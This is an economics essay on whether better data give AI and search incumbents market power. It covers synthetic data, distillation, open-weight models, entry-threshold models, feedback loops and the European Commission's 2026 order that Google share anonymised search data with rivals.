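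Augmented data fill gaps in a real dataset. Amazon built a program to rank job applicants and trained it on past applications, most of which came from men. The program learned to mark down applications that mentioned women's teams. Amazon could have added invented applications from successful women, but it would have needed to know what those should look like, and its data contained too few real examples to show this.

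An entrant that knows the rules governing an outcome can simulate good substitute data with few or no real records. A program can learn chess by playing against itself, for example, because the rules determine what every move does. Nobody has such rules for what people mean when they type an unfamiliar phrase, or for which treatment a hospital's patients will stop taking, so simulation is a poor substitute when the incumbent's advantage comes from having observed how people behave.

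Abbott and Marar accept that synthetic data can't completely replace real data, but they cite a study in which models trained only on synthetic images beat models trained on the corresponding real ones. The synthetic images came from a text-to-image model trained on an enormous number of real pictures. The study shows that an entrant can sometimes use a generator instead of collecting pictures, but someone still had to collect the pictures used to train the generator.

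Model collapse occurs when models that learn from other models' output get worse over time. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one record in 1,000 shows a rare disease, and a firm trains a model on 1,000 synthetic records drawn at that rate. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows the disease, in which case a model trained only on those records will never generate it. If each new model generates the 1,000 records used to train the next, the chance that the disease has vanished rises to 53% after the second round and 63% after the third.

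Mixing real records back in at each round prevents this permanent loss if the firm has real records of the rare disease. That condition can be hard for an entrant to meet, because it often lacks data on rare cases. In the Cliqz experiment, for example, more data helped with rare searches long after it had stopped helping with popular ones.

### Distillation

An entrant can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's stronger model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The answers are cheap. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000, while the 10,000 lawyer-written problems in the earlier example cost $2.55 million. However, a lawyer may catch mistakes that the stronger model makes.

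Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

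People disagree about how much of the Chinese developers' progress distillation explains. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All of them have an interest in the answer, and none of their statements separates the effect of distillation from that of better algorithms, more computing power or the developers' own data. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the rival's answers, and compare the results.

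Distillation suits a firm that wants to catch up cheaply more than one that wants to lead, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. It also copies only what appears in that model's answers, so an entrant can't learn what a search engine's click records or a hospital's outcomes show unless the rival's model was trained on them and its answers reflect them. The supplier can close an account or change its terms, so an entrant that plans to distil again next year may not have access.

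### Building on an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. An entrant that starts from such a model gets much of the benefit of the model's training text without collecting that text. The download is usually free and takes hours, whereas training a comparable model might take months and cost many millions of dollars. The entrant still pays for computers to run the model and for any data needed to adapt it.

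For many uses, the loss of quality from using an open-weight model instead of a closed one has become fairly small. Abbott cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the gap between the best closed and open-weight models on some benchmarks fell from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the leading closed ones by some months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

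A delay of some months matters a lot to a firm that wants to sell the best general chatbot, but hardly matters to one that makes software for tax advisers if the model is good enough for the job. Abbott uses the narrowing gap as evidence against lasting data advantages, but an entrant that uses another developer's open model still relies on that developer to pay for training data and to keep publishing the results.

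An entrant also needs to check the licence. Meta, for example, has required companies to get a special licence for a Llama model if their products and services together had more than 700 million monthly active users when it released the model. That condition wouldn't affect a newcomer. A more common problem is that developers often publish a model's parameters without disclosing its training data, which makes it harder for an entrant to find biases or judge whether a copyright claim might follow.

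An open model doesn't contain the private records that matter most in some markets. An entrant that builds a hospital prediction tool on an open model, for example, doesn't need trillions of tokens of general text, but it still has to persuade a hospital to share its records.

Many entrants find both open models and open datasets on Hugging Face, which hosted over 300,000 models and 250,000 datasets by August 2024, according to figures that Abbott and Marar cite. Reviewers of Nvidia's purchase of the company therefore have reason to ask whether Nvidia could make these substitutes harder to use. Nvidia, which sells the chips many developers train on, could in principle charge for downloads, favour models that run best on its chips, or learn what its competitors' customers are building. Openly licensed files can move to another host, so owning the site does not mean owning the data. But a small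 developer would lose time finding and checking the files elsewhere, and some might never reappear.

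## Judging whether better data gives market power

An entrant that has bought, borrowed and generated all the data it can may still have a worse product than the incumbent. This gap gives the incumbent market power only if its better data makes its product better, users respond to the difference, and rivals cannot catch up at a cost they could recover.

Better data gives a firm little market power if any step from data to accuracy to users to pricing is weak. Suppose ten times as much data makes an app two percentage points more accurate, and each point attracts 1% of users. The extra data brings the incumbent only 2% more of the market, which is hardly enough to let it raise its price.

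If the second link is weak, the incumbent may still have market power from another source. Allcott and colleagues found that many people stay with a search engine out of habit. Its owner can let the results get worse without losing these users, and giving a rival better data would do little to reduce this power.

### How large a quality gap an entrant can survive

Suppose a market is worth 100 and entry costs 20. Economists often model users' choices with a logit rule, which here gives the entrant a market share of

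share = 1 / (1 + e^(bg))

where g is the incumbent's lead in quality and b is how sensitive users are to quality. The entrant needs 20% of the market to break even. If b is 1, e^g can therefore be at most 4, so the entrant can survive a gap of up to ln 4, or about 1.39 units. With a gap of one unit it gets 27% of the market and makes a profit of 7. With a gap of two it gets 12% and loses 8.

The largest gap the entrant can survive is ln(100/F − 1)/b, where F is the cost of entry.

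| Users' sensitivity (b) | Entry costs 10 | Entry costs 20 | Entry costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.39 | 2.77 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

If users become twice as sensitive to accuracy, the largest accuracy gap an entrant can survive is halved. A small lead in accuracy could therefore keep entrants out of a market like fraud detection for banks, where buyers measure accuracy closely, but not a market where people barely notice the difference.

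The threshold also gives a rough measure of market power. If b is 1 and entry costs 20, an incumbent that is three units ahead can let its quality fall by about 1.6 units before an entrant could break even. It may be able to let quality fall further if entrants expect it to raise quality again as soon as they enter.

The example favors the entrant by assuming that everyone considers switching and that competition doesn't reduce profits. If 34% of users never reconsider, as Allcott and colleagues estimate for search, the entrant needs 30% of the rest and can survive a gap of at most 0.83. If instead competition halves the value of the market, the limit falls to 0.41.

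*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports scores from LMSYS, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. In November 2024, OpenAI's best model had a 55.3% chance of beating Google's. LMSYS scores also follow a logit rule, so this lead equals about 0.21 units in the example. A gap of 1.39 units would mean winning 80% of the time. Leading chatbots were therefore much closer in quality than the gap that stops entry in the example, though LMSYS scores don't capture the effect of habit on which chatbot people use.

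Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, argue that algorithms that learn from less data may help incumbents more than entrants, even though needing less data would seem to help entrants catch up. A 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a firm with 100 million users than to one with a million. Some products must also reach a minimum level of performance before anyone will buy them. If a delivery robot must complete 95% of trips unaided, an algorithm that raises the incumbent's rate from 90% to 96% and the entrant's from 80% to 88% makes only the incumbent's robot good enough to sell.

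### When the feedback loop tips a market

In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) distinguishes two ways data can reinforce a lead. In across-user learning, data from many customers improve the product for everyone, which attracts more customers, who provide more data. In within-user learning, a customer's own data improve the product for that customer, who then uses it more.

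Within-user learning gives existing users a reason to stay, but it doesn't help the incumbent win someone who has never used the product. If this is the incumbent's only advantage, an entrant can compete for new users on equal terms. Across-user learning gives the incumbent a better product for new users as well, so it's more likely to tip a market, meaning that one firm ends up with nearly all of it.

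A simple calculation gives a condition for tipping. Suppose two firms' difference in quality is a × ln(user ratio), where the ratio is the leader's number of users divided by the other firm's. This is the logarithmic learning curve that fitted Bing's data. With the logit rule,

ln(next year's user ratio) = a × b × ln(this year's user ratio)

If a × b is 0.5, a leader with four times as many users as its rival will have twice as many as its rival next year and 1.4 times as many the year after, so its lead gradually disappears. If a × b is 1.5, the leader will have eight times as many next year and about 23 times as many the year after. The market tips if a × b is greater than 1, which requires both that data keep improving the product and that users respond strongly.

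A weaker loop can still magnify other advantages. If a well-known brand would give a firm 60% of the market without learning from data, a loop with a × b = 0.5 raises its share to 69%.

Allcott and colleagues' predictions for Google and Bing imply that a × b is only about 0.02, even if users respond as strongly as the margin of error allows. That is far too small to tip the market. The loop could be stronger for a small search engine, which has more to gain from data on rare queries.

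Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) are much more pessimistic in *Competing with Big Data*. In their model, two firms repeatedly decide how much to invest in improving their products. Each collects data from its users at no extra cost, and the data make further improvements cheaper. From almost any initial difference in quality, the market eventually tips to one firm, and the weaker firm never regains more than a negligible share.

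Both firms then have little reason to innovate. The leader can match any improvement at a lower cost, so the weaker firm gives up. The leader knows this and cuts its own spending too.

The result assumes that each firm keeps its data to itself and that quality has no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a limit, the leader would run out of improvements and the weaker firm could catch up. They compare this with aircraft manufacturing, where practice makes production cheaper but costs eventually stop falling. A manufacturer can also get a competitor's know-how by hiring its engineers, whereas a search engine that hires Google's engineers doesn't get Google's logs.

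So the model applies better to products that more data would still improve a lot. It fits rare searches better than popular ones, for which Cliqz's results stopped improving after about a fifth of its data.

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models firms that learn in different ways and at different rates. An incumbent's advantage in the model depends on the shape of the firms' learning curves, how much data each has accumulated and what customers believe. Beliefs matter because customers might accept a slightly worse product today if they expect it to improve, but an entrant that everyone expects to fail won't get the data it needs to succeed.

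Hagiu and Wright write in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that people usually "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers". In *Data-enabled learning*, they argue that data usually lock customers in less than ordinary network effects do. This seems right for most products. A messaging app is useless until your friends join, but a translation app with few users can be useful on its first day.

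### How an incumbent can keep an entrant out

*Entry deterrence by exploiting economies of scope in data aggregation* (Guijarro, Vidal and Pla, 2025) models an incumbent that buys data with a possible entrant in mind, whereas the incumbent so far has just collected data and waited. One supplier sells only to the incumbent, and a second sells to anyone. Only the incumbent can combine the two kinds of data, which are worth more together than apart.

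The incumbent first decides how much exclusive data to buy. The entrant sees this and decides whether to pay the cost of entry. Then whichever firms are in the market buy from the second supplier, whose price rises with the total amount they buy.

Exclusive data hurt the entrant indirectly. They make the second supplier's data more valuable to the incumbent, which buys more and pushes up the price. The entrant then buys less and earns less.

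The model has three possible outcomes. Entry is blockaded if the exclusive data the incumbent would buy without any threat of entry is enough to keep the entrant out. The incumbent deters entry if it buys extra exclusive data to keep the entrant out. It accommodates entry if letting the entrant in is more profitable than buying enough data to stop it. The researchers solved the model numerically for different costs.

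| Cost parameter for exclusive data | Low entry cost | Medium entry cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Blockaded | Blockaded |
| 0.67 | Deterred | Blockaded |
| 0.83 | Accommodated | Deterred |
| 1.00 | Accommodated | Deterred |

The incumbent lets the entrant in when exclusive data are expensive, economies of scope are weak and entry is cheap. Stronger economies of scope and cheaper exclusive data both make it more worthwhile to keep the entrant out.

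The directions of the model's effects are more reliable than the numbers. As printed, the equations give the entrant a revenue of 0.05 even if it buys no data. That is about 70 times the highest entry cost the researchers tried, so the entrant would always enter. Their results presumably count only revenue above 0.05. The model also leaves out the customers who buy the final product. Deterring entry therefore comes out better for society than accommodating it, but Guijarro and colleagues note that including customers would make a monopoly worse than competition between the two firms.

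An incumbent can also use the design of its product to deter entry. In Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu's *Markets for Models* (2025), firms sell predictions to a customer who can buy several and average them, as a bank might with credit scores. A prediction can be wrong because of bias, which is the model's average error across possible training samples, or variance, which comes from chance features of the sample it was trained on. A second firm's model is useful mainly because averaging cancels some of the chance errors, but averaging can't cancel a bias that both models share.

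The incumbent may therefore choose a model with less variance but more bias than its most accurate one. A second model would then improve the prediction less, so the entrant stays out and the customer gets a worse prediction from a monopolist.

#### Refusing to sell, and choosing to share

The simplest way for a firm to keep a data advantage is not to sell the data. *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024), a survey of the economic literature, concludes that firms' ability to trade data with each other is a key factor in whether market power emerges and lasts.

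The medical-scan example from the beginning shows why an incumbent may not sell its data to a competitor, even though copying the data costs almost nothing. The incumbent earned €90 million alone and would earn €40 million with a competitor. Selling the dataset would therefore cost it €50 million in profit, but the competitor would pay at most €40 million, so no price would be acceptable to both.

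The licensing deals described earlier fit this reasoning. Wiley sells scientific publications to AI companies that aren't scientific publishers, but Google saw supplying search results to Anthropic as a threat to its own products. An analyst should ask whether the incumbent sells its data to direct competitors, because sales to other customers don't show that an entrant could buy the data.

The reluctance mainly concerns training data, which a competitor needs to build a product at all. Firms also use input data, the current information behind each prediction, such as traffic speed. Gans points out that sharing input data changes how intensely existing firms compete rather than how many there are, and that firms may share it voluntarily. *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence (Gans, 2024/2026)*, a summary of the survey, records that he has done paid antitrust consulting and has financial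 or advisory ties to AI start-ups.

Some firms even give data to a stronger competitor. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* (Bhargava, Dubus and colleagues, 2024) models a specialist whose market a large technology company enters. If the specialist shares its data, the large company benefits whenever the specialist sells more, and so competes less aggressively. One of the paper's examples is Mobvoi, which requires users of its Pro 5 smartwatch to give Google access to their data, although Google sells competing watches. Both firms can gain from this while customers face higher prices and less innovation.

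*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) describes firms that share data mainly to limit their losses. In one example, a firm that shares nothing loses all its users once an AI company buys data from outside experts. If the firm shares just enough to make those purchases unnecessary, it keeps about a quarter of its original payoff. Widespread data sharing is therefore weak evidence that a market is competitive.

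### Why few firms may remain without a data gap

A market with only a few firms may look like one with a data barrier, but good data can reduce the number of firms even if everyone has the same amount. In a simple version of Dasaratha and colleagues' model, all firms use the same method on separate datasets of equal size. With N firms in the market, where N is at least two, each can charge

price = V / (N(N − 1))

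where V is the variance of each firm's predictions. Firms enter as long as this price covers the cost of entry.

Suppose entry costs 1. Four firms enter if V is 12, three if more observations reduce V to 6, two if V falls to 2, and only one if it falls further. Fewer firms enter because each model has become so accurate that buying another hardly helps. Customers do best when V is exactly 2. Any further improvement leaves a single firm, which can charge as much as its predictions are worth.

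More variables can first increase and then reduce the number of firms. Suppose 50 variables matter equally, there is some random noise, and each firm has 100 observations. Under the model's formula, with suitable units, V is 4.6 if firms have 10 of the variables, 9.1 if they have 30 and 1.0 if they have all 50. If entry costs 1, there are two firms with 10 variables, three with 30 and one with 50. Estimating more effects from the same observations makes predictions noisier at first, but eventually the variables leave little of the outcome unexplained.

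This applies most naturally to buyers who can combine predictions. Few people ask three chatbots a question and average the answers.

Fixed costs can have a similar effect. Korinek and Vipra find large economies of scale and scope in foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. They cite an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. A large developer can spread that cost over more customers, and also over many products, because one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays.

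Spending on computing for leading models had been growing about threefold a year. If revenue grows more slowly, the market can support fewer developers, regardless of who has the data. Korinek and Vipra think feedback from user data does affect competition in this market, but say that such data are "not the main source of quality gains". They also describe a different feedback loop, in which a developer with better models uses them to build the next ones faster.

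Their main example of successful entry is xAI, which had a model in the top three 17 months after it was founded. They take this to mean that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. But xAI also had a close relationship with the social network X, so it's a poor example of entry without data.

#### Concentration among firms that use AI

The effect on firms that use AI can differ from the effect on firms that develop it. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, models an economy in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large firms adopt first because they can spread that cost over more sales. As AI improves or gets cheaper, they use more of it and gain market share. Eventually smaller firms can afford it too and win some of that share back.

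Concentration in the model rises until about 15% of firms have adopted AI and then falls. This pattern remains even when firms can combine AI with their own data, which might seem to favour large firms permanently. The researchers put US adoption at about 18%, so they expect concentration to fall. But 18% is close enough to 15% that a modest error in either number could mean the US has not yet reached the peak.

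They also compared industries, measuring AI adoption by job advertisements that list AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, a one-standard-deviation larger rise in AI hiring went with an increase of about eight percentage points in the largest firm's share of sales. From 2019 to 2025, the corresponding increase was 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

However, the same difference in AI hiring went with a roughly 5% larger increase in markups (prices relative to costs) in the first period and 4% in the second. The model's explanation is that better or cheaper AI lowers adopters' costs and they keep some of the saving. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to treat falling concentration as proof of falling market power.

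Falling prices can be misleading for a similar reason. The OECD reports that prices for AI models have declined sharply in every market segment, but developers' margins would still have grown if costs fell even faster. Korinek and Vipra give better evidence of strong competition in 2024, reporting that many observers thought leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

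### Comparing data-rich and data-poor developers

Consumer data doesn't seem to give a decisive advantage in building general models. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and has far more data on consumers than Anthropic does, but its models score lower. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*), and Anthropic's model at 65 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Anthropic was also slightly ahead two years earlier. Korinek and Vipra report LMSYS scores of 1286 for its best model and 1267 for Meta's Llama 3.1, which means Anthropic's model had about a 53% chance of winning a comparison between the two.

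This is good evidence that having a lot of consumer data isn't enough to lead in general capability. It doesn't measure how much the data help, because Muse Wonder might have scored even lower without them, and the two developers differ in other ways that affect the scores.

- They may have used different amounts of computing power. In Mihet and colleagues' model, access to processed data can partly substitute for computing power, so a comparison that ignores one can misjudge the other.
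- Their researchers differ in skill and experience. Korinek and Vipra describe Meta as a latecomer to language models, and note that talented researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power and other talented people.
- Holiday photographs and birthday messages are a different kind of data from expert solutions to programming problems, and probably teach a model much less about fixing software.
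- The score of 65 is for Fable 5.2 at its highest setting. The score of 44 is for Muse Wonder and not for Muse Wonder Full, which Meta introduced in the same announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026).

A better test would be to train the same model with and without the user data and compare how well the two versions perform in the product the firm wants to sell. Moonshot did roughly this when it removed material about hacking from Kimi's training.

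#### Where personal data may matter more

A defender of the data-barrier argument could reply that general ability is the wrong thing to test. If you ask an assistant to book the usual restaurant for your sister's birthday, it needs to know which restaurant, which sister and when. Being better at mathematics doesn't give a model that information. Meta's data might therefore improve a personal assistant more than it improves a model's score on an index of general ability.

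The reply is plausible, but the advantage has limits. Much of it is within-user learning, which helps the incumbent keep existing users more than it helps win new ones. A user can also tell a new assistant the most important facts, or let it read their calendar and email. The incumbent's advantage is greater if it can block that access or if the useful information is spread over years of small choices.

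In advertising, the value of personal data depends on how much advertising space is available. Gans gives an example based on his earlier work with Susan Athey. Suppose there are k products, each of which interests a different group of consumers. Without data, a platform shows each advertisement to everyone, and only one viewer in k is interested. With perfect predictions it reaches the same interested people with a k-th of the advertisements. If a is the space each advertiser's market gets per consumer, the platform's profit is proportional to

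without predictions: a(1 − a)  
with predictions: ka(1 − ka)

If the platform can choose any amount of space, its highest profit is 1/4 with or without predictions. Predictions only let it show fewer advertisements. But if there are five products and the platform can use only a tenth of a unit of space, perhaps because people hate a crowded phone screen, its profit is 0.09 without predictions and 0.25 with them. Personal data are therefore worth most to a platform that is short of space, and may add little to the profit of a website with plenty.

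### Assessing power across linked products

If Radsch is right that looking at one product at a time hides the power of companies that use data across many products, even a good test of each product can miss that power.

In the entry example, suppose the incumbent's assistant is 1.2 units better than an entrant's when it uses only data from the assistant itself. This is below the threshold of 1.39, so entry looks profitable. If data from the incumbent's shopping service add another 0.3 units, the gap is 1.5 and the entrant stays out. Someone who looked only at the assistant's own data would wrongly conclude that the market was open. An analyst could avoid this mistake and still study a single market by measuring how good the assistant is with all the data the incumbent uses for it.

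It's harder to judge the market power of a firm that enters one market to collect data for another. Suppose a company loses 5 a year on a free fitness app but uses the app's data to earn an extra 12 in advertising, for an overall gain of 7. A specialist in fitness apps has no advertising business, so it can't afford to offer its app for free. An analyst who looked only at fitness apps would see a low price and an unprofitable firm, neither of which suggests market power.

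In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model of connected markets, a firm that dominates one market can use its data to tip a second in its favour, even if traditional firms already serve it, and then move on to a third. They call this a domino effect. It requires that entering the next market isn't too expensive and that data from each market improve the product in the other.

That second condition doesn't always hold. Amazon's sales forecasts for one product market didn't become more accurate when it added data from others. Radsch is right that an investigation should follow data across products, but it should also test each connection. For the fitness app, this would mean removing its data from the advertising system and measuring how much revenue falls. If revenue barely changes, the company must have another reason for running the app at a loss, and its ability to sustain losses may threaten a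 specialist more than its data does.

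## Designing access to an incumbent's data

A court or regulator that traces an incumbent's market power to its data can order the incumbent to share that data. The order has to specify who may apply, which fields they get, how detailed and fresh the records are, what recipients pay, what they may do with the data, and how to protect the people the records describe. These choices affect each other. For example, a strict privacy rule can remove the records that entrants lack, and a low price doesn't help a firm that can't qualify.

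The European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 on Google's search data addresses all of these choices in unusual detail. It applies the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts special duties on very large platforms, known as gatekeepers. Under the Act, a gatekeeper that runs a search engine must give rival search engines anonymised click-and-query data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. This duty comes with gatekeeper status, so the Commission did not have to prove that Google's data give it market power, though it did call the gap in data a considerable barrier to entry.

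### How Google's first offer lost the rare queries

Google began licensing a search dataset in March 2024, the day before the duty took effect. PPC Land's analysis of the Commission's full reasoning describes a quarterly file of about 30 billion rows. Google charged €1.50 to €9 per thousand unique queries, depending on the buyer's revenue, and a full quarter cost up to €9.9 million. These prices imply that each file held about 1.1 billion unique queries.

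To protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It also withheld figures for any result that fewer than five signed-in users had seen. Together, the rules removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, but only 30% to 40% of all searches.

A small example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose 1,000 people make one search each. Ten popular queries get 65 searches each, and the other 350 people each type a unique query. A threshold of 30 keeps only the ten popular queries, so the file covers 650 of the 1,000 searches but loses 350 of the 360 different queries, or 97%.

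Real searches are similarly lopsided. Over 13 months, 80% to 90% of distinct queries worldwide came from only one user each. Even a rule that kept only queries typed by two or more people would therefore remove at least 80% of distinct queries.

A dataset can lose most of its variety this way and still be enormous. Google's file had a huge number of observations but poor coverage of subjects. That suits an entrant poorly, because it can learn about popular queries from its own users. In the Cliqz experiment, rare queries were the ones that still benefited from more data.

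The offer had other faults. The data were 4.5 months old on average, gave quarterly totals instead of individual searches, and located users only by country. Potential buyers called the price unaffordable. Google found one licensee, which bought only a small sample. The offer clearly failed, but the weak demand doesn't show how much the missing queries contributed.

### Who qualifies and what they receive

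The Commission replaced most of Google's terms.

| | Google's offer | The 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Search engines, but not AI chatbots | Search engines, including chatbots with search |
| Test for query text | 30 users typed the same query | More than 50 users used each term in it |
| Unique queries removed by that test | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Level of detail | Quarterly totals by country | Individual searches by region |
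| Age of data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Price | €1.50–€9 per thousand queries | Incremental cost plus a capped return |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |

Google argued that AI chatbots are virtual assistants rather than search engines. The Commission answered that a chatbot with search has a component that crawls, indexes and ranks web pages much as any search engine does. Companies such as OpenAI can therefore apply for access.

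The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a guide to the decision, sets out the other conditions. An applicant must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Google can reject firms under EU sanctions and firms controlled by countries that pose serious security risks. Every applicant must pass an independent audit before it receives data, another within six months of starting to use the data, and one a year after that.

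These conditions keep out firms that only want to collect personal data, but they also exclude the smallest entrants, which have the least data of their own. A one-year-old search engine with 60,000 users and €10 million in funding would have to wait another year. The Commission accepts that some genuine entrants will be excluded, and suggests that firms that receive the data could supply them with better search results in the meantime. Google wanted a higher minimum number of users.

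In choosing the data fields, the Commission started from the principle that Google should share whatever it collects to improve its own search engine, subject to anonymisation. Recipients will see the query as typed and as corrected, every link on the results page and its position, what the user clicked, and roughly how long the user looked at each item. The data cover Google's AI Overviews and its chatbot-style AI Mode. The Commission left Gemini for later talks, although it argues that search data give Google's chatbots an advantage over their rivals.

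A missing field, such as clicks on advertisements, can make shared data misleading. In the Commission's example, people search for "odm", which can refer to hockey or to a type of manufacturer. Suppose 70% click an advertisement about hockey, 10% click an ordinary link about hockey and 20% click an ordinary link about manufacturers. Someone who saw only the clicks on ordinary links would conclude that twice as many people wanted manufacturers as hockey, when 80% wanted hockey. Under the final terms, Google must reveal that most users clicked an advertisement, but not where it led. A rival will know not to trust the clicks on ordinary links but may not be able to work out what people wanted.

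Google must send the data in daily batches, at least seven days after the searches. This delay hardly matters for learning what people mean by "jaguar", but it makes the data useless for ranking reports of last night's match. Recipients still need data from their own users or another source for queries about today's news.

### Keeping rare queries while hiding who typed them

The new privacy method keeps more queries because it tests their parts instead of the whole text. Google's software first finds names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details and treats each as one term, then splits the rest into words. A query passes if each of its terms appeared in the searches of more than 50 signed-in users in Europe over 13 months.

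The query "why does my boiler whistle at night" passes even if only one person searched for it, because all its words are common. A query containing a private home address fails unless more than 50 people have searched for that address. Google must also drop roughly the longest 5% of unique queries in each language.

Google then removes account names, internet addresses and exact times. Each remaining search must belong to a group of at least 1,000 signed-in users who searched on the same day, in the same region and language, on the same type of device. If the group is too small, Google replaces the region with the country. If it is still too small, Google deletes the record. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000. Google may link up to three closely related queries by the same person, such as a misspelt search and its correction.

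This method disproportionately removes rare queries, such as the names of very rare medicines and tiny villages, and perhaps Lithuanian searches made on a tablet in Portugal. The remaining data will therefore help a search engine serve the people who make these queries less than the overall removal rate suggests.

Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. For example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" would become "dundrum to red cow", which could equally come from someone planning to drive. A rival couldn't learn from these replacements how people phrase unusual requests. The Commission calculated that over 13 months fewer than 10% of unique queries would keep their original wording.

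### Google's privacy objections

In April 2026 Google said that its security team had taken less than two hours to link queries in the proposed dataset, including some about pregnancy, to named people. It also argued that the law requires data to be anonymous before they leave Google, so contracts with recipients can't make up for weak anonymisation. Recipients have their own search logs, often from the same people, and Google doubts that anyone could reliably catch them comparing those logs with the shared data.

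The Commission replied that Google had tested the measures for at least two months, with 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts, and had presented carefully chosen worst cases. Google had started its tests with the April draft, before the Commission raised the minimum group size to 1,000.

The legal disagreement is partly about whom the law protects. The Commission says that Google must hide the person who searched, but not the people they searched for, so a search for the footballer Kylian Mbappé can stay in the data. It also counts contracts as a safeguard, so technical measures have to reduce the risk of identification to a low level, and contracts and audits then have to make it insignificant. Recipients must keep the data in a separate system, may not try to identify anyone, and must delete the data after 13 months.

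Two outside experts tested the method for the Commission by trying to work out which searches came from the same person. For searches on similar topics in groups of 1,000, they were right as little as 10% of the time. In another test, a language model proposed 30,000 sets of searches that might each have come from one person, and the experts checked the five most sensitive. None directly identified anyone. Google found that their report gave a success rate of 20% for very similar queries in groups of 5,000, when the correct figure was about 50%.

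Neither Google's tests nor the Commission's settle how risky the data are. Google showed that a determined team could identify some people in a draft version, but not what share of users this affected. The Commission's experts checked so few cases by hand that they could easily have missed a rare but serious one. A better test would draw random records from the final dataset, give attackers realistic outside information, and count how many people they identify correctly. The attackers would at least not have a number linking all of a person's searches, which is what made the search logs AOL released in 2006 so dangerous.

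The public consultation is not much help either. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about it and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The rivals who supported sharing also had an interest in the outcome.

### A price based on cost

Google wanted a price based on the data's value. Its estimates of that value varied by method, and the highest was more than $20 billion. The Commission instead limited the price to the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a reasonable return on the capital this requires. Google can't charge for collecting the data unless it shows that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collection. It may add a margin for very large recipients, but not for small and medium-sized firms.

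A cost-based price can still be high if there are few recipients, because they split the common costs equally. Suppose these costs are €6 million upfront plus €2 million a year. With ten recipients, each pays €1.6 million over five years, about what Google used to charge its smallest customers for one quarter. With two, each pays €8 million. The first firms to consider applying may not know which price they will face.

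Equal shares also favour large firms. With a share of €1.6 million, a search engine with 50,000 users would pay €32 per user over the five years. ChatGPT, for which OpenAI has declared 159 million monthly users in the EU, would pay about one cent per user. Basing the shares on revenue would reduce this difference, but then large recipients would subsidise their smaller competitors.

### What recipients may do with the data

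Recipients may use the data to improve their search engines, for example by ranking pages better, correcting spelling or deciding which pages to crawl. A chatbot developer may use the data to improve how its chatbot finds web pages, but not to train the general-purpose language model that writes the answers. Recipients also can't use the data to build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results.

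The ban on model training limits the remedy to search, but auditors may struggle to enforce it. A developer might train one model to choose web pages and then use that model's choices to train another. Recipients must document every model they train on the data and test whether it reproduces private records, which should make these chains of models easier to trace.

The privacy rules also reduce the data's economic value to recipients. A recipient may not merge Google's records with its own, so it loses some of the gain from combining complementary data. It can still train a ranking model on Google's data and use that model in its own search engine.

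Access ends after five years, and with a 13-month limit on keeping data, a recipient will soon after have only the models it trained. If it has not attracted enough users by then, those models will become outdated and it will be short of data again. The limit encourages recipients to build their own technology, but it may be too short for a market in which habits change slowly, and the Commission can revisit it.

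### The lawsuit and the timetable

Google had until November 2026 to finalise the dataset and has until January 2027 to set the final price. It is unclear whether Google met the November deadline. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says Google must start sharing the data in January 2027.

Google sued on 29 September 2026. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google filed the challenge at the EU General Court, citing privacy and security. Google also asked the court to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes Google's complaint about having to share "people's private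 search history without sufficient anonymization". The term "search history" is misleading because the dataset links at most three queries by the same person.

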